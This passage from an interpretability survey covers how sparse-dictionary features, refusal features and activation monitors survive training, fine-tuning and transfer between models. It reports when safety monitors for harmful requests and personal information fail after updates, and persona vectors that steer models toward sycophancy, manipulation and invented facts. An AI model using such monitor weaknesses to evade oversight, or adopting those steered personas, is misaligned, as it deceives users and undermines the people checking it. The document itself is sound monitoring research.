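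The choice of checkpoints can greatly change how many features appear to be lost during training. He et al. fitted a crosscoder to weights instead of activations, using the model's unembedding matrix at 32 checkpoints. This matrix turns the last activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. For Pythia-1B, 24% of the features peaked early and then decayed. When they left out every checkpoint before step 256, the share fell to 0.02%. The proportions also varied with the size and sparsity of the dictionary.

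Long lifetimes may partly reflect the crosscoder's bias toward shared features, which grows with the number of checkpoints. If we ignore the sparsity penalty, learning a concept present at 20 checkpoints reduces the total error ten times as much as learning an equally strong and equally common one present at two. Short-lived concepts are therefore the most likely to be missing from the dictionary, and their lifetimes can't be measured if they are.

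Matching separately trained SAEs has the opposite bias. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE at each of seven Pythia checkpoints and linked features whose activations had a correlation of at least 0.5. They called a feature persistent if it stayed matched in at least four of the six checkpoints after the start. In Pythia-160M, only 51 features qualified, while 2,408 were active at the end of training. Ge and colleagues found that most emergent features last in the same model. Random variation between SAE training runs can break a match at any checkpoint, and each SAE was trained on only about 256,000 activations, so most of the broken matches are probably weak evidence of change in the model.

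The firing patterns of the 51 features at step 1,000 already resembled the final ones, while their directions were still close to random. When Stecher and colleagues put the step-1,000 directions into the final SAEs, the model's loss rose by 0.96, about as much as when they removed the features (0.90). The features had therefore persisted in the sense of firing on the same inputs, but their early directions were useless to the finished model.

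### One concept, several features in turn

A crosscoder can also split one long-lived concept into a series of short-lived features. In the 98,304-feature dictionary, Ge and colleagues found three features that fire on long passages of repeated text. Each exists for one continuous stretch of training, and the stretches don't overlap. Someone measuring feature lifetimes would therefore count three concepts that the model learned and then dropped.

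They looked for similar features in dictionaries of five sizes, requiring a cosine similarity above 0.7. After step 2,000, almost every checkpoint had exactly one active feature for this concept at every dictionary size. But the active feature changed between checkpoints, and the total number of different features rose from three in the smallest dictionary to eight in the largest. This is latent decoupling spread over time. The concept persisted, but a large dictionary had room for a separate feature for each slightly different firing pattern.

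Ge and colleagues describe such cases as rare and mostly confined to features that fire often. Still, when a feature vanishes, a researcher should check whether a similar one appeared at the same checkpoint before concluding that the model lost the concept.

### What a feature does at each checkpoint

Decoder length can stay constant while a feature's usefulness changes. In one of Ge and colleagues' grammar tests, the model has to choose the right verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Three features related to the phrase between the noun and verb each contributed most at different points in training.

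Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, built their method around such contributions. They used far fewer checkpoints, chosen by jumps in the model's accuracy at matching verbs to subjects and by shifts in its middle-layer activations. They labeled checkpoints by the number of tokens the model had been trained on.

| Model | Checkpoints chosen | Three-way crosscoder |
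|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128M, 1B, 4B, 286B | 1B, 4B, 286B |
| OLMo-1B | 2B, 4B, 33B, 3T | 4B, 33B, 3T |
| BLOOM-1B | 550M, 6B, 55B, 341B | 6B, 55B, 341B |

They also trained a crosscoder on each neighbouring pair. Every dictionary had 16,384 features. Training took about 6 hours on one GPU for a pair and 12 hours for a triplet.

To measure what a feature contributes, they start from the model's preference for the wrong verb form:

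$$m = \log p(\text{wrong}) - \log p(\text{correct})$$

The feature's indirect effect (IE) at a checkpoint is the amount by which m rises when they set the feature to zero. A positive effect means the feature was helping the model choose correctly. Removing thousands of features one by one would be slow, so they estimate the effects from gradients and treat any below 0.1 as zero. The relative indirect effect at checkpoint c is that checkpoint's share of the total:

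$$\text{RelIE}_i^{c} = \frac{|\text{IE}_i^{c}|}{\sum_{c'} |\text{IE}_i^{c'}|}$$

Feature 3852 in the Pythia triplet fires on "man", usually as a noun but sometimes inside words such as "manned". Its published shares are [0.52, 0.01, 0.46]. Effects of 5.24, 0.12 and 4.64, for example, would produce these shares, because they total 10 and dividing each by 10 gives 0.524, 0.012 and 0.464. The feature mattered at 1 billion tokens, hardly mattered at 4 billion, and mattered again at 286 billion.

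If Bayazit and colleagues had compared only two of these checkpoints and found the same effects, their classification of the feature would have depended on which two they chose. They assign a feature to the earlier checkpoint if the later one's share of the combined effect is below 0.3, and to the later checkpoint if that share is above 0.7.

| Checkpoints compared | Later checkpoint's share | Verdict |
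|---|---|---|
| 1B and 4B | 0.01 / 0.53 = 0.02 | Lost |
| 4B and 286B | 0.46 / 0.47 = 0.98 | New |
| 1B and 286B | 0.46 / 0.98 = 0.47 | Shared |

The separate pairwise crosscoders offer a partial check on the real feature. In the 1B and 4B crosscoder, a feature for words starting with "man" had a share of 0.10 at the later checkpoint, which supports the drop. The published list for 4B and 286B has no feature with that description, so the evidence for the return comes only from the triplet crosscoder.

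A clear effect from removing a feature is evidence that the concept is present, but the concept may also be present when the share is near zero. Removing a feature has no effect if its decoder vector has length zero, or if later layers no longer respond to its direction, as in the earlier refusal example. At 4 billion tokens, the model may still have represented "man" but used other features to choose the verb.

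The shares also don't show whether a feature helped or hurt, because the formula uses absolute values. A feature that helped early and did equal harm later would score the same as one that helped throughout. The shares cover only verb agreement, so a feature that scores zero at every checkpoint can still be essential for another task.

Bayazit and colleagues compared their measure, the relative indirect effect, with the relative decoder norm by removing the ten most important features for each task, one at a time. In Pythia, the ratio of the damage at two checkpoints had a rank correlation of 0.945 with the relative indirect effect and 0.787 with the relative decoder norm. The first correlation is unsurprisingly higher, since the indirect effect estimates that same damage. The more useful result is that the relative decoder norm does fairly well among features known to matter. The test doesn't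 show how many other features keep long decoder vectors without having any effect.

Among the 100 most important Pythia features, those shared by two checkpoints were mostly shared by the 4B-token and 286B-token checkpoints, between which the model's accuracy hardly changed. Few were shared by the 1B and 286B checkpoints, and these were often hard to interpret or fired on punctuation and line breaks. Ge and colleagues' timeline suggests this is because most features form after 1B tokens, which is about step 500 of Pythia's training, so few features existed at that point that could persist, except simple detectors for single tokens.

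Features can also disappear because a broader one takes over. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, some of the important early features worked for only one language, while later ones covered several. Bayazit and colleagues read this as merging. If they are right, a count of surviving features would include an English feature among the losses even though the model could still represent what that feature represented. But they inferred the merging from lists of features at each stage and didn't trace particular features into their successors.

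Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that with so few checkpoints, the results depend on which ones are chosen. Their three Pythia checkpoints include none between 4B and 286B tokens, a span that covers almost 99% of training, so the crosscoder would miss a feature that appeared and disappeared within it. The crosscoder also reconstructs the final checkpoint least well. Replacing the model's activations with the crosscoder's output raised the loss by 0.03 at 1B tokens and 0.54 at 286B, so some concepts that seem to have faded by the end may still be in the model but missing from the dictionary.

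### Forgetting as lost capacity or a misread signal

Measuring a feature's length or causal effect doesn't explain why a model gets worse at something it once did well. This is the central problem of continual learning, in which one network is trained on a series of tasks and each new task often damages performance on the old ones. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) traces the damage to changes in the direction or length of a feature's vector. Either change can reduce the feature's capacity, meaning how cleanly it stands apart from other features, or cause later layers to read it incorrectly.

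They measure the capacity of feature i by comparing its vector with every feature vector in the layer, including itself:

$$C_i = \frac{(d_i \cdot d_i)^2}{\sum_j (d_i \cdot d_j)^2}$$

Suppose a layer has a refusal feature and one other feature, which stays at (0, 1), and an old readout measures refusal along (1, 0).

| Refusal vector | What happened | Capacity | Old readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Nothing | 1 | 1 |
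| (0.5, 0) | Faded | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | Rotated towards the other feature | 0.74 | 0.8 |
| (0.4, 0.3) | Rotated and faded | 0.41 | 0.4 |

In the second row the concept is intact, and a readout twice as strong would restore the old behaviour. Duan's retrained probes were this kind of repair. In this small example, a readout along (1.25, 0) gives exactly 1 for the rotated refusal vector and 0 for the other feature, so Masip and colleagues' claim that later layers can't recover lost capacity is too strong here. Their claim is more realistic when a layer has more features than dimensions, because a readout then generally can't avoid all the other features.

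In a simplified model, they also derive which features a new task will disturb. With learning rate η, a new readout w and correct answers y, training moves feature i's vector on average by

$$\Delta d_i = -\eta\left(\sum_j (w \cdot d_j)\,\mathbb{E}[f_i f_j] - \mathbb{E}[y f_i]\right) w$$

If the feature never fires on the new task, both averages are zero and its vector stays where it is. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, can still weaken it. The features at risk are those that fire on the new task but mean something different there or don't help with it.

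In simulations with 80 known features in 20 dimensions, performance could fall even though the features had become stronger. When successive tasks used the same features in the same way, the old readouts lost 21% of their accuracy, but a linear probe lost almost none. The old readouts decoded the strengthened features incorrectly.

To study a real network, where the features are unknown, Masip and colleagues used a crosscoder. They trained a small image model on five tasks in sequence. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, and each had its own output layer. They then trained one crosscoder on the five saved versions of the model and followed the five most important features for each task. In the last layer, these features' decoder vectors typically grew while the model learned their task and shrank afterwards, with little increase in overlap. Rebuilding the old readouts from the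 features' new directions restored accuracy for the first task but barely helped the others. The researchers conclude that fading caused most of the accuracy loss.

The crosscoder may have exaggerated the fading, because its loss includes the kind of length penalty that Minder and colleagues found can shrink weak features too far. The dictionary was also small, with 192 features, and Masip and colleagues haven't tested how much the result depends on its size. When all five tasks shared one output layer, the lengths fell less and overlap became a bigger problem, so fading isn't a general rule even for this network.

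## Testing whether a feature's meaning and effect survive

An unchanged feature number or a long decoder vector suggests that a concept survived a model change, but neither shows what the feature means or does in the new model. Researchers use five kinds of test to check this, listed from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What it asks | What a pass can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in firing | Is the feature active on the same text in both models? | Different strengths on that text |
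| Agreement in strength | Does the feature rise and fall together in both models? | Two different concepts that tend to occur together |
| Label transfer | Does a description written for one model fit the other? | A vague description, or a changed effect |
| Causal effect | Does adding or removing the feature change both models' output in the same way? | Different effects on prompts that nobody tried |
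| Practical use | Does a tool built on the old model still work on the new one? | Changes to anything the tool doesn't read |

### Agreement in firing and strength

Agreement scores depend heavily on how the dictionary chooses its active features. Joint selection makes each feature available to every model on exactly the same tokens, which produces a high correlation by itself. Suppose the joint rule activates a feature on a share p of tokens, and each model then gives it a strength with mean μ and standard deviation σ, independently of the other model. Over all tokens, including those where both strengths are zero, the correlation is

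$$r = \frac{(1-p)\,\mu^2}{(1-p)\,\mu^2 + \sigma^2}$$

With p = 0.01, μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the correlation is 0.80, even though the feature's strengths in the two models are unrelated whenever it is active. If the feature were selected separately for each model and only half of the selections matched, the correlation would be about 0.40.

Ognev and colleagues measured agreement under both kinds of selection on 300,000 positions of text, using correlation and top-50 overlap. For the overlap, they listed the 50 positions where a feature fired most strongly in each model, then counted the positions that two models' lists shared. By chance, the lists would share almost none. The table gives the median feature's score.

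| Dictionary | Correlation, joint | Correlation, solo | Top-50 overlap, joint | Top-50 overlap, solo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 0.94 | 0.00 | 34 | 0 |
| SharedSAE | 0.90 | 0.79 | 33.5 | 31.5 |
| Universal SAE | – | 0.00 | – | 28 |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterward | – | 0.43 | – | 13.5 |

SPARC is slightly ahead of SharedSAE under joint selection and far behind it under solo selection. Despite SPARC's zeros under solo selection, all four models using it still selected the same 49 of their 128 features on an average token, compared with 59 for SharedSAE. The zeros come from Gemma's narrow use of SPARC's dictionary, described earlier. Because of it, pairs that include Gemma are compared only on common features, where the correlation is 0.74 to 0.77. The other pairs include many thousands of rare features that don't agree at all, and these dominate the median.

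Comparing only each dictionary's 13,065 most-used features is fairer. The solo overlap is then 33 for SharedSAE, 28 for the Universal SAE, 19 for SPARC and 13 for the matched SAEs. SharedSAE still has the highest overlap, but SPARC's features do agree in part.

The bottom row of the table is the baseline without a shared dictionary, which pairs features from separate SAEs by highest activation correlation. Two SAEs trained on Qwen3 from different seeds scored 0.77 by this method, so SharedSAE gives about as much agreement between different models as matching gives within one model. Part of that agreement comes from SharedSAE's cross-reconstruction loss. In shorter runs, removing this loss lowered the correlation from 0.87 to 0.70 and the number of top-50 positions common to all four models from 20 to 10.

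The agreement also holds on Wikipedia text, which SharedSAE had not seen in training, with a median solo correlation of 0.72. The features selected in all four models account for most of what the dictionary reconstructs. Keeping only these features explained 73% of the variance on average, compared with 80% for each model's full set of 128.

Even so, two features can be highly correlated without having the same meaning, as in the earlier example of French text and accented letters.

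### Whether descriptions transfer

To test meaning directly, Ognev and colleagues took 100 SharedSAE features, had a language model describe them, and scored the descriptions with a framework called FADE. It measures four properties:

- **Clarity:** whether the description is specific and unambiguous.
- **Responsiveness:** whether the feature's activity corresponds to the described concept.
- **Purity:** whether the description singles out this feature's activity from unrelated activity.
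- **Faithfulness:** whether intervening on the feature affects the described behaviour.

The researchers used two kinds of label for features. The first was a single description based on examples selected using all four models together. The second was the clearest of four descriptions, each based on a different model's examples. They kept a feature only if its label reached a clarity of 0.9 in at least one model, then scored the label in all four.

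| Label | Features kept | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared description | 17.2% | 0.850 | 0.569 | 0.401 | 0.207 |
| Clearest of four descriptions | 30.0% | 0.894 | 0.597 | 0.422 | 0.205 |

Clear labels therefore transferred well, but even with four attempts, 70% of the sampled features had no clear label to transfer. This is mostly a problem with automatic labelling rather than with sharing. When each label had to be clear in the model under test, 10.6% of SharedSAE's shared labels passed, compared with 4.1% to 10.2% for separate SAEs.

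The averages also include the model in which the label had already passed. For the clearest-of-four labels, that model's clarity must be between 0.9 and 1, so the other three average 0.86 to 0.89. The loss in transfer is still small.

The researchers also correlated the scores between models without first removing unclear labels. Clarity, responsiveness and purity each correlated at about 0.9. This is weaker evidence of shared meaning than it appears, because in every model vague labels score badly and precise labels for common words score well.

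In a blind test, each feature was labeled separately for each of the four models, and the labels described the same concept for 88 of 90 features (98%). This rate can't be extended to the whole dictionary, because the features were chosen partly because their strengths were already highly correlated across the models. Only 15 of the 90 represented abstract topics or patterns of discourse. The rest concerned words, phrases or syntax.

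Some tests of whether a feature keeps its meaning are too easy to be useful for comparing methods. In one test, researchers took features that detected ten categories of content in one model and measured how precisely the corresponding features detected the same categories in another. SharedSAE kept essentially all of the original precision, and SAEs that were trained separately and then matched still kept 97%.

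Meanings also seem to carry over to the post-trained Llama 3.2 1B, which was added to the frozen dictionary later. Its feature for "would" in hypothetical statements correlated at 0.95 to 0.99 with the four original models, and its feature for hedging, as in "perhaps" or "may be", correlated at 0.74 to 0.86. These are two of only six concept features that passed a demanding search that began with 13 families of concepts from earlier research.

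### Whether the feature has the same effect

SharedSAE does worst on faithfulness, the only FADE score that involves intervening on the model. Among labels that were clear in the model under test, SharedSAE's average faithfulness was 0.28, compared with 0.32 to 0.41 for separate SAEs. None of these differences was statistically significant, but samples this small could miss a real one. Faithfulness also varied more between models, with a correlation of 0.37 for shared labels and 0.46 for the clearest labels.

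Ognev and colleagues then calculated two other scores for each labelled feature. The input score measures how well a feature reflects the model's input, and the output score measures how strongly it influences the model's output. The correlations between models, averaged over the six pairs, were 0.52 for input scores and 0.48 for output scores. A correlation of 0.5 means that one model's scores account for only a quarter of the variation in the other's. Even a perfect correlation of output scores would not prove that the effects match, since a feature could strongly promote medical terms in one model and legal terms in the other.

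A more direct test compares the words a feature promotes in each model. The researchers added each of 280 features to fresh text at four times its typical strong activation, then listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, compared with 0.00 for mismatched features. This probably understates the agreement because translations don't count as matches, and one geology feature promoted English words in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen. But the chosen features fired with unusually high agreement, so typical features may overlap less.

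Finally, they steered each model with 12 shared features, using 16 prompts and several strengths. An AI jury, blinded to the conditions, judged whether each continuation contained the feature's concept. Steering at the feature's normal strong activation raised the share of continuations containing the concept by 16 to 22 percentage points, and the text stayed almost as coherent as before. Steering with random features at the same strength changed the share by at most 4 points.

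Features for topics such as geology steered all four models, but detectors for month names, large quantities and citation years steered none of them. A feature that has no effect in the new model may therefore have had none in the old one either. An auditor has to measure the original effect first, then measure how much of it remains. The relative indirect effect makes a similar comparison across training checkpoints.

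### Translating persona vectors from Llama to Qwen

Steering can also test a group of shared features together. A persona vector is a direction that pushes a model toward a character trait, and researchers can find one without a sparse dictionary. Jiralerspong and Bricken took vectors for "evil", "sycophantic" and "hallucinating" behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B and translated them for Qwen3 8B with their crosscoder:

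1. Compare the persona vector with the Llama decoder vectors of all the shared features.
2. Select the ten features with the highest cosine similarity, and use each similarity as a weight w.
3. Average the Qwen decoder vectors of the same ten features with these weights.
4. Rescale the result to the length of the original persona vector.

$$v^{\text{Qwen}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, d_i^{\text{Qwen}}}{\sum_i w_i} \qquad w_i = \cos\left(d_i^{\text{Llama}},\, v^{\text{Llama}}\right)$$

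For example, suppose two features are selected, with weights 0.4 and 0.2, and their Qwen vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their weighted average is (0.67, 0.33), which becomes (0.89, 0.45) when rescaled to length 1.

No feature in the dictionary matched a persona closely. The highest cosine similarity was 0.38 for sycophancy, 0.35 for evil and 0.26 for hallucination. Even so, the translated vectors made Qwen flatter the user, give manipulative answers and invent Nobel Prize winners, much as the originals did in Llama.

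The evidence consists of example responses for three personas, translated in one direction only. There are no scores and no comparison with randomly chosen shared features. That comparison matters most for hallucination, because its ten features included formal writing, corporate language and the punctuation of structured data, and adding ten arbitrary features might also make a model invent facts. The features for the evil persona are more convincing, since they included sadistic violence and manipulation. But because the test uses ten features at once, it would probably succeed even if several of them had different meanings in the two models.

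### The exclusivity score

To test single features, Jiralerspong and Bricken developed an exclusivity score that doesn't rely on the crosscoder's alignment of the models. The score uses model stitching, which *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) applied to probes, steering vectors and whole SAEs. Stitching trains two linear maps, each with a constant term, one from the first model's activations to the second's and one in the opposite direction. The maps are trained to predict the target model's activations and to undo each other.

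The exclusivity score is computed by mapping a feature's decoder vector from one model into the other, then steering the first model with the original vector and the second with the translated one. The steering uses three open-ended prompts, such as "Tell me something", at strengths from 0 to 10. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.1, rates how similar the changes in behaviour are, from 1 to 5. The score is 6 minus this rating, so 5 means the effect did not carry over at all and 1 means it carried over almost perfectly.

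Jiralerspong and Bricken sampled 500 shared features and 500 exclusive features for each model, from both a standard crosscoder and their own dedicated design. They kept only features that were active, had a reliable description and steered their own model clearly, and they checked 25 of the judge's ratings by hand. Exclusive features from the dedicated design received a score of 5 more often than those from the standard crosscoder, many of which received a 1. Shared features scored almost the same in both designs.

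A high exclusivity score is weak evidence that a concept was lost, because the map between the models may be wrong. In one published example, a Llama feature for floating islands scored 5. Steering with it made Llama describe island resorts, but steering with the translated vector made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Qwen surely has some concept of an island, so the map probably pointed to the wrong direction.

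Chen and colleagues found similar failures between more closely related models. Steering vectors that changed the language of a response transferred well from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B for some languages and poorly for others. When they ran text through the first part of the 2B model and then the last part of the 9B model, the loss was 3.28, compared with 2.36 for the 9B model alone. Mapping between Llama and Qwen is probably harder, because they come from different developers.

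The published formula for the score may add to the problem. If the map is T(x) = Wx + b, adding a feature's vector d to an activation changes the mapped activation by

$$T(x + d) - T(x) = Wd$$

The constant b cancels out, so Chen and colleagues omit it when they translate feature vectors. Jiralerspong and Bricken give the translated vector as Wd + b, which adds the same constant to every feature. This shared constant might explain why Qwen's output contains phrases about "the user" in three of their five published examples, although two other features in the examples have different effects.

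The judge can also overrate similarity. It gave the highest similarity rating to a feature for legal language because both models kept using the word "problem". At one strength, Qwen mostly repeated "the user is the user", and the judge had been instructed to ignore gibberish. A low exclusivity score is therefore useful evidence that a feature's effect persisted, but only if the responses are coherent enough for a person to check.

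### Activation monitors after a model update

Practical tests measure whether a tool built on the old model still works on the new one. The largest is Duan's benchmark of activation monitors, from June 2026. The full design combined two chat models (Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B), four monitors, twelve updates, six layers and five frozen probes per setting, for a total of 2,880 cases. The results cover 2,520 of these, because the rest needed quantized versions of Gemma that weren't available.

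Complete failures, which Duan defined as an AUC below 0.70, follow the same pattern as the big drops described earlier. None of the 840 quantization cases failed completely, but 13.75% of the fine-tuning cases did. Merging the LoRA matrices into the model's weights instead of keeping them separate made almost no difference, so the cause is the update itself rather than the way the model runs.

The monitors also differed greatly from one another:

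| Monitor | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal | 7.9% | 0% |

The effective sample is smaller than 2,520 because the five probes in each of the 504 settings learned from overlapping samples of the same examples. Many of the settings were also near-duplicates, since each merged model used the same fine-tuning as its unmerged version.

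To repair the monitors, Duan ran the same unlabelled text through the old and updated models and fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones. Duan then applied the frozen probe to the mapped activations. In a separate set of 216 cases, 111 monitors needed repair, and this method repaired all 111 without new labels. A monitor counted as repaired if it recovered half of its lost AUC, which is a lenient standard, but many did much better. Monitors for personal information returned to an AUC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched text made the monitors worse, so the repair depended on a real correspondence between the models.

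### Probes that keep working after a rotation

A probe can still work after fine-tuning, even when the direction it reads has moved a long way. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (October 2026), Tsatsos trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The training set, XSTest, has 450 prompts, which include harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, and harmful questions with the same words. Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had written.

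The safety direction, which runs from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one, turned by 30 to 35 degrees in the distilled models and by 17 to 34 degrees in the chat models. Yet the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on 1,974 prompts from another source.

A probe can still work after a rotation because it measures only one direction. Suppose the difference between unsafe and safe prompts changes from (2, 0) to (2, 1.5), a rotation of 37 degrees. A probe along (1, 0) still measures a difference of 2, and if the spread of scores along that direction hasn't changed, the AUC stays the same. The distilled models' results partly fit this explanation. With evenly spread data, a rotation of 30 to 35 degrees should leave a frozen probe with 82% to 86% of the separation a new probe could achieve. The frozen probes kept 88% to 98%. Tsatsos treats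 this pattern as exploratory because it comes from only four model families.

These results agree with Duan's where the two studies overlap most, though the overall findings seem to conflict. Duan's refusal monitor, which also used XSTest to separate safe from unsafe prompts, was the most stable of the four, and its median AUC fell by only 0.005. Layer choice may also explain some of the apparent conflict, because Tsatsos chose the best layer for each probe, while Duan tested six fixed layers, some of which may have been more fragile.

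A monitor can need a new threshold even when its AUC is stable, because AUC measures only how well the probe ranks prompts, not how accurate its alarms are. On the second prompt set, the probes at their default threshold flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts in the base models and 38% to 68% in the distilled models. Even in the base models, a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the second set.

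Part of the surviving signal probably reflects harmful-sounding wording rather than actual harm. On the second set, a classifier that saw only the words of the prompt scored 0.64, compared with 0.67 to 0.84 for the base models' probes.

### What this implies for dictionary features

Neither study tested dictionary features, which may be more fragile than probes. A probe combines thousands of numbers to make one labelled distinction, and changes in scale don't affect its AUC, whereas a slight weakening can switch off a TopK feature. In the earlier study of quantization, rounding Gemma 2 2B to four bits damaged 55% of its features, while Duan's monitors rarely showed large drops, even with four-bit models. The studies used different rounding methods and measures, but a working monitor doesn't prove that individual features are intact.

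Rotation, however, is weak evidence that a feature has been lost, as it is for probes. Turns of 17 to 35 degrees correspond to cosines of 0.96 to 0.82, so such features would pass the usual cutoff of 0.7, but many would fail a cutoff of 0.9. (Tsatsos measured the angles after rescaling the activations, so they aren't exactly comparable with angles between decoder vectors.) Under distillation, 38 directions unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", turned by similar amounts. A feature's rotation therefore needs to be compared with that of other features before it counts as a change specific to one concept.

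Duan's repair suggests another test, in which an auditor maps the new model's activations back to the old coordinates and then applies the old SAE. If a missing feature returns on held-out text, its direction probably moved rather than disappeared. But the map might reconstruct a lost concept from others that usually accompany it, so the test should include text where the concept appears without them.

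### A protocol for one model change

The following protocol combines these tests for a fine-tuned model. It requires five SAEs for one layer, which takes a lot of compute, so it suits a short list of important features better than a whole dictionary.

1. **Fix the rules.** Choose the features, text, prompts, scores and thresholds before examining the new model's results. Duan did this for the definitions of a big drop and a complete failure.
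2. **Train the seed controls.** Train three SAEs on the old model and two on the new one, with the same text, size and sparsity rule but different seeds and data orders. The first old SAE supplies the features, the second shows which of them are reproducible, and the third provides the same-model baseline. If a feature has no match in the second SAE, these comparisons can't determine whether it survived.
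3. **Hold out text.** Use one set of text to pair the features and another to score the pairs. Choosing the best of thousands of partners and scoring it on the same tokens exaggerates the agreement. Include text from a new source and text written to activate each feature.
4. **Encode each model alone.** Compare the first old SAE with the third old SAE and with both new ones, using correlation and top-50 overlap. Set the threshold at the 5th percentile of the old-model scores. If a feature fails in both new SAEs, apply the first old SAE to the new activations, with and without a map back to the old coordinates, to check whether the concept has moved. With a crosscoder, latent scaling can provide a further check.
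5. **Test the label.** Write the description from the old model's examples, then have a judge who doesn't know which model is which use it to predict where the feature fires in each.
6. **Test the effect.** Remove the feature from each model on the same prompts, then add it at the same multiple of its normal strength. Repeat this with random features that fire about as often. If removal has an effect only in the old model, remove similar features from the new model too, because the behaviour may now depend on several.

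With a 5th-percentile threshold, about 50 of every 1,000 unchanged features will fail a comparison by chance. Requiring a feature to fail in both new SAEs reduces this number, but not to the 2.5 expected if the tests were independent, because both comparisons use the same old SAE.

Suppose an auditor applies the protocol to a refusal feature, using 200 harmful prompts for the causal test, and obtains these invented results:

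| Test | Control | Threshold set beforehand | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.91 in the third old SAE | At least 0.72 | 0.86 and 0.84 in the new SAEs | Pass |
| Top-50 overlap | 38 in the third old SAE | At least 20 | 31 and 29 in the new SAEs | Pass |
| Label accuracy | 90% in the old model | At least 80% | 87% in the new model | Pass |
| Fall in refusals after removal | At most 3 points for random features | At least half the old effect | 56 points in the old model, 8 in the new | Fail |

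The feature still fires on the same text and its description still fits, but it has lost most of its effect. The auditor could keep the description and use the feature as a monitor after checking its alarm threshold, but would have to rebuild any intervention that controlled refusals by removing the feature.
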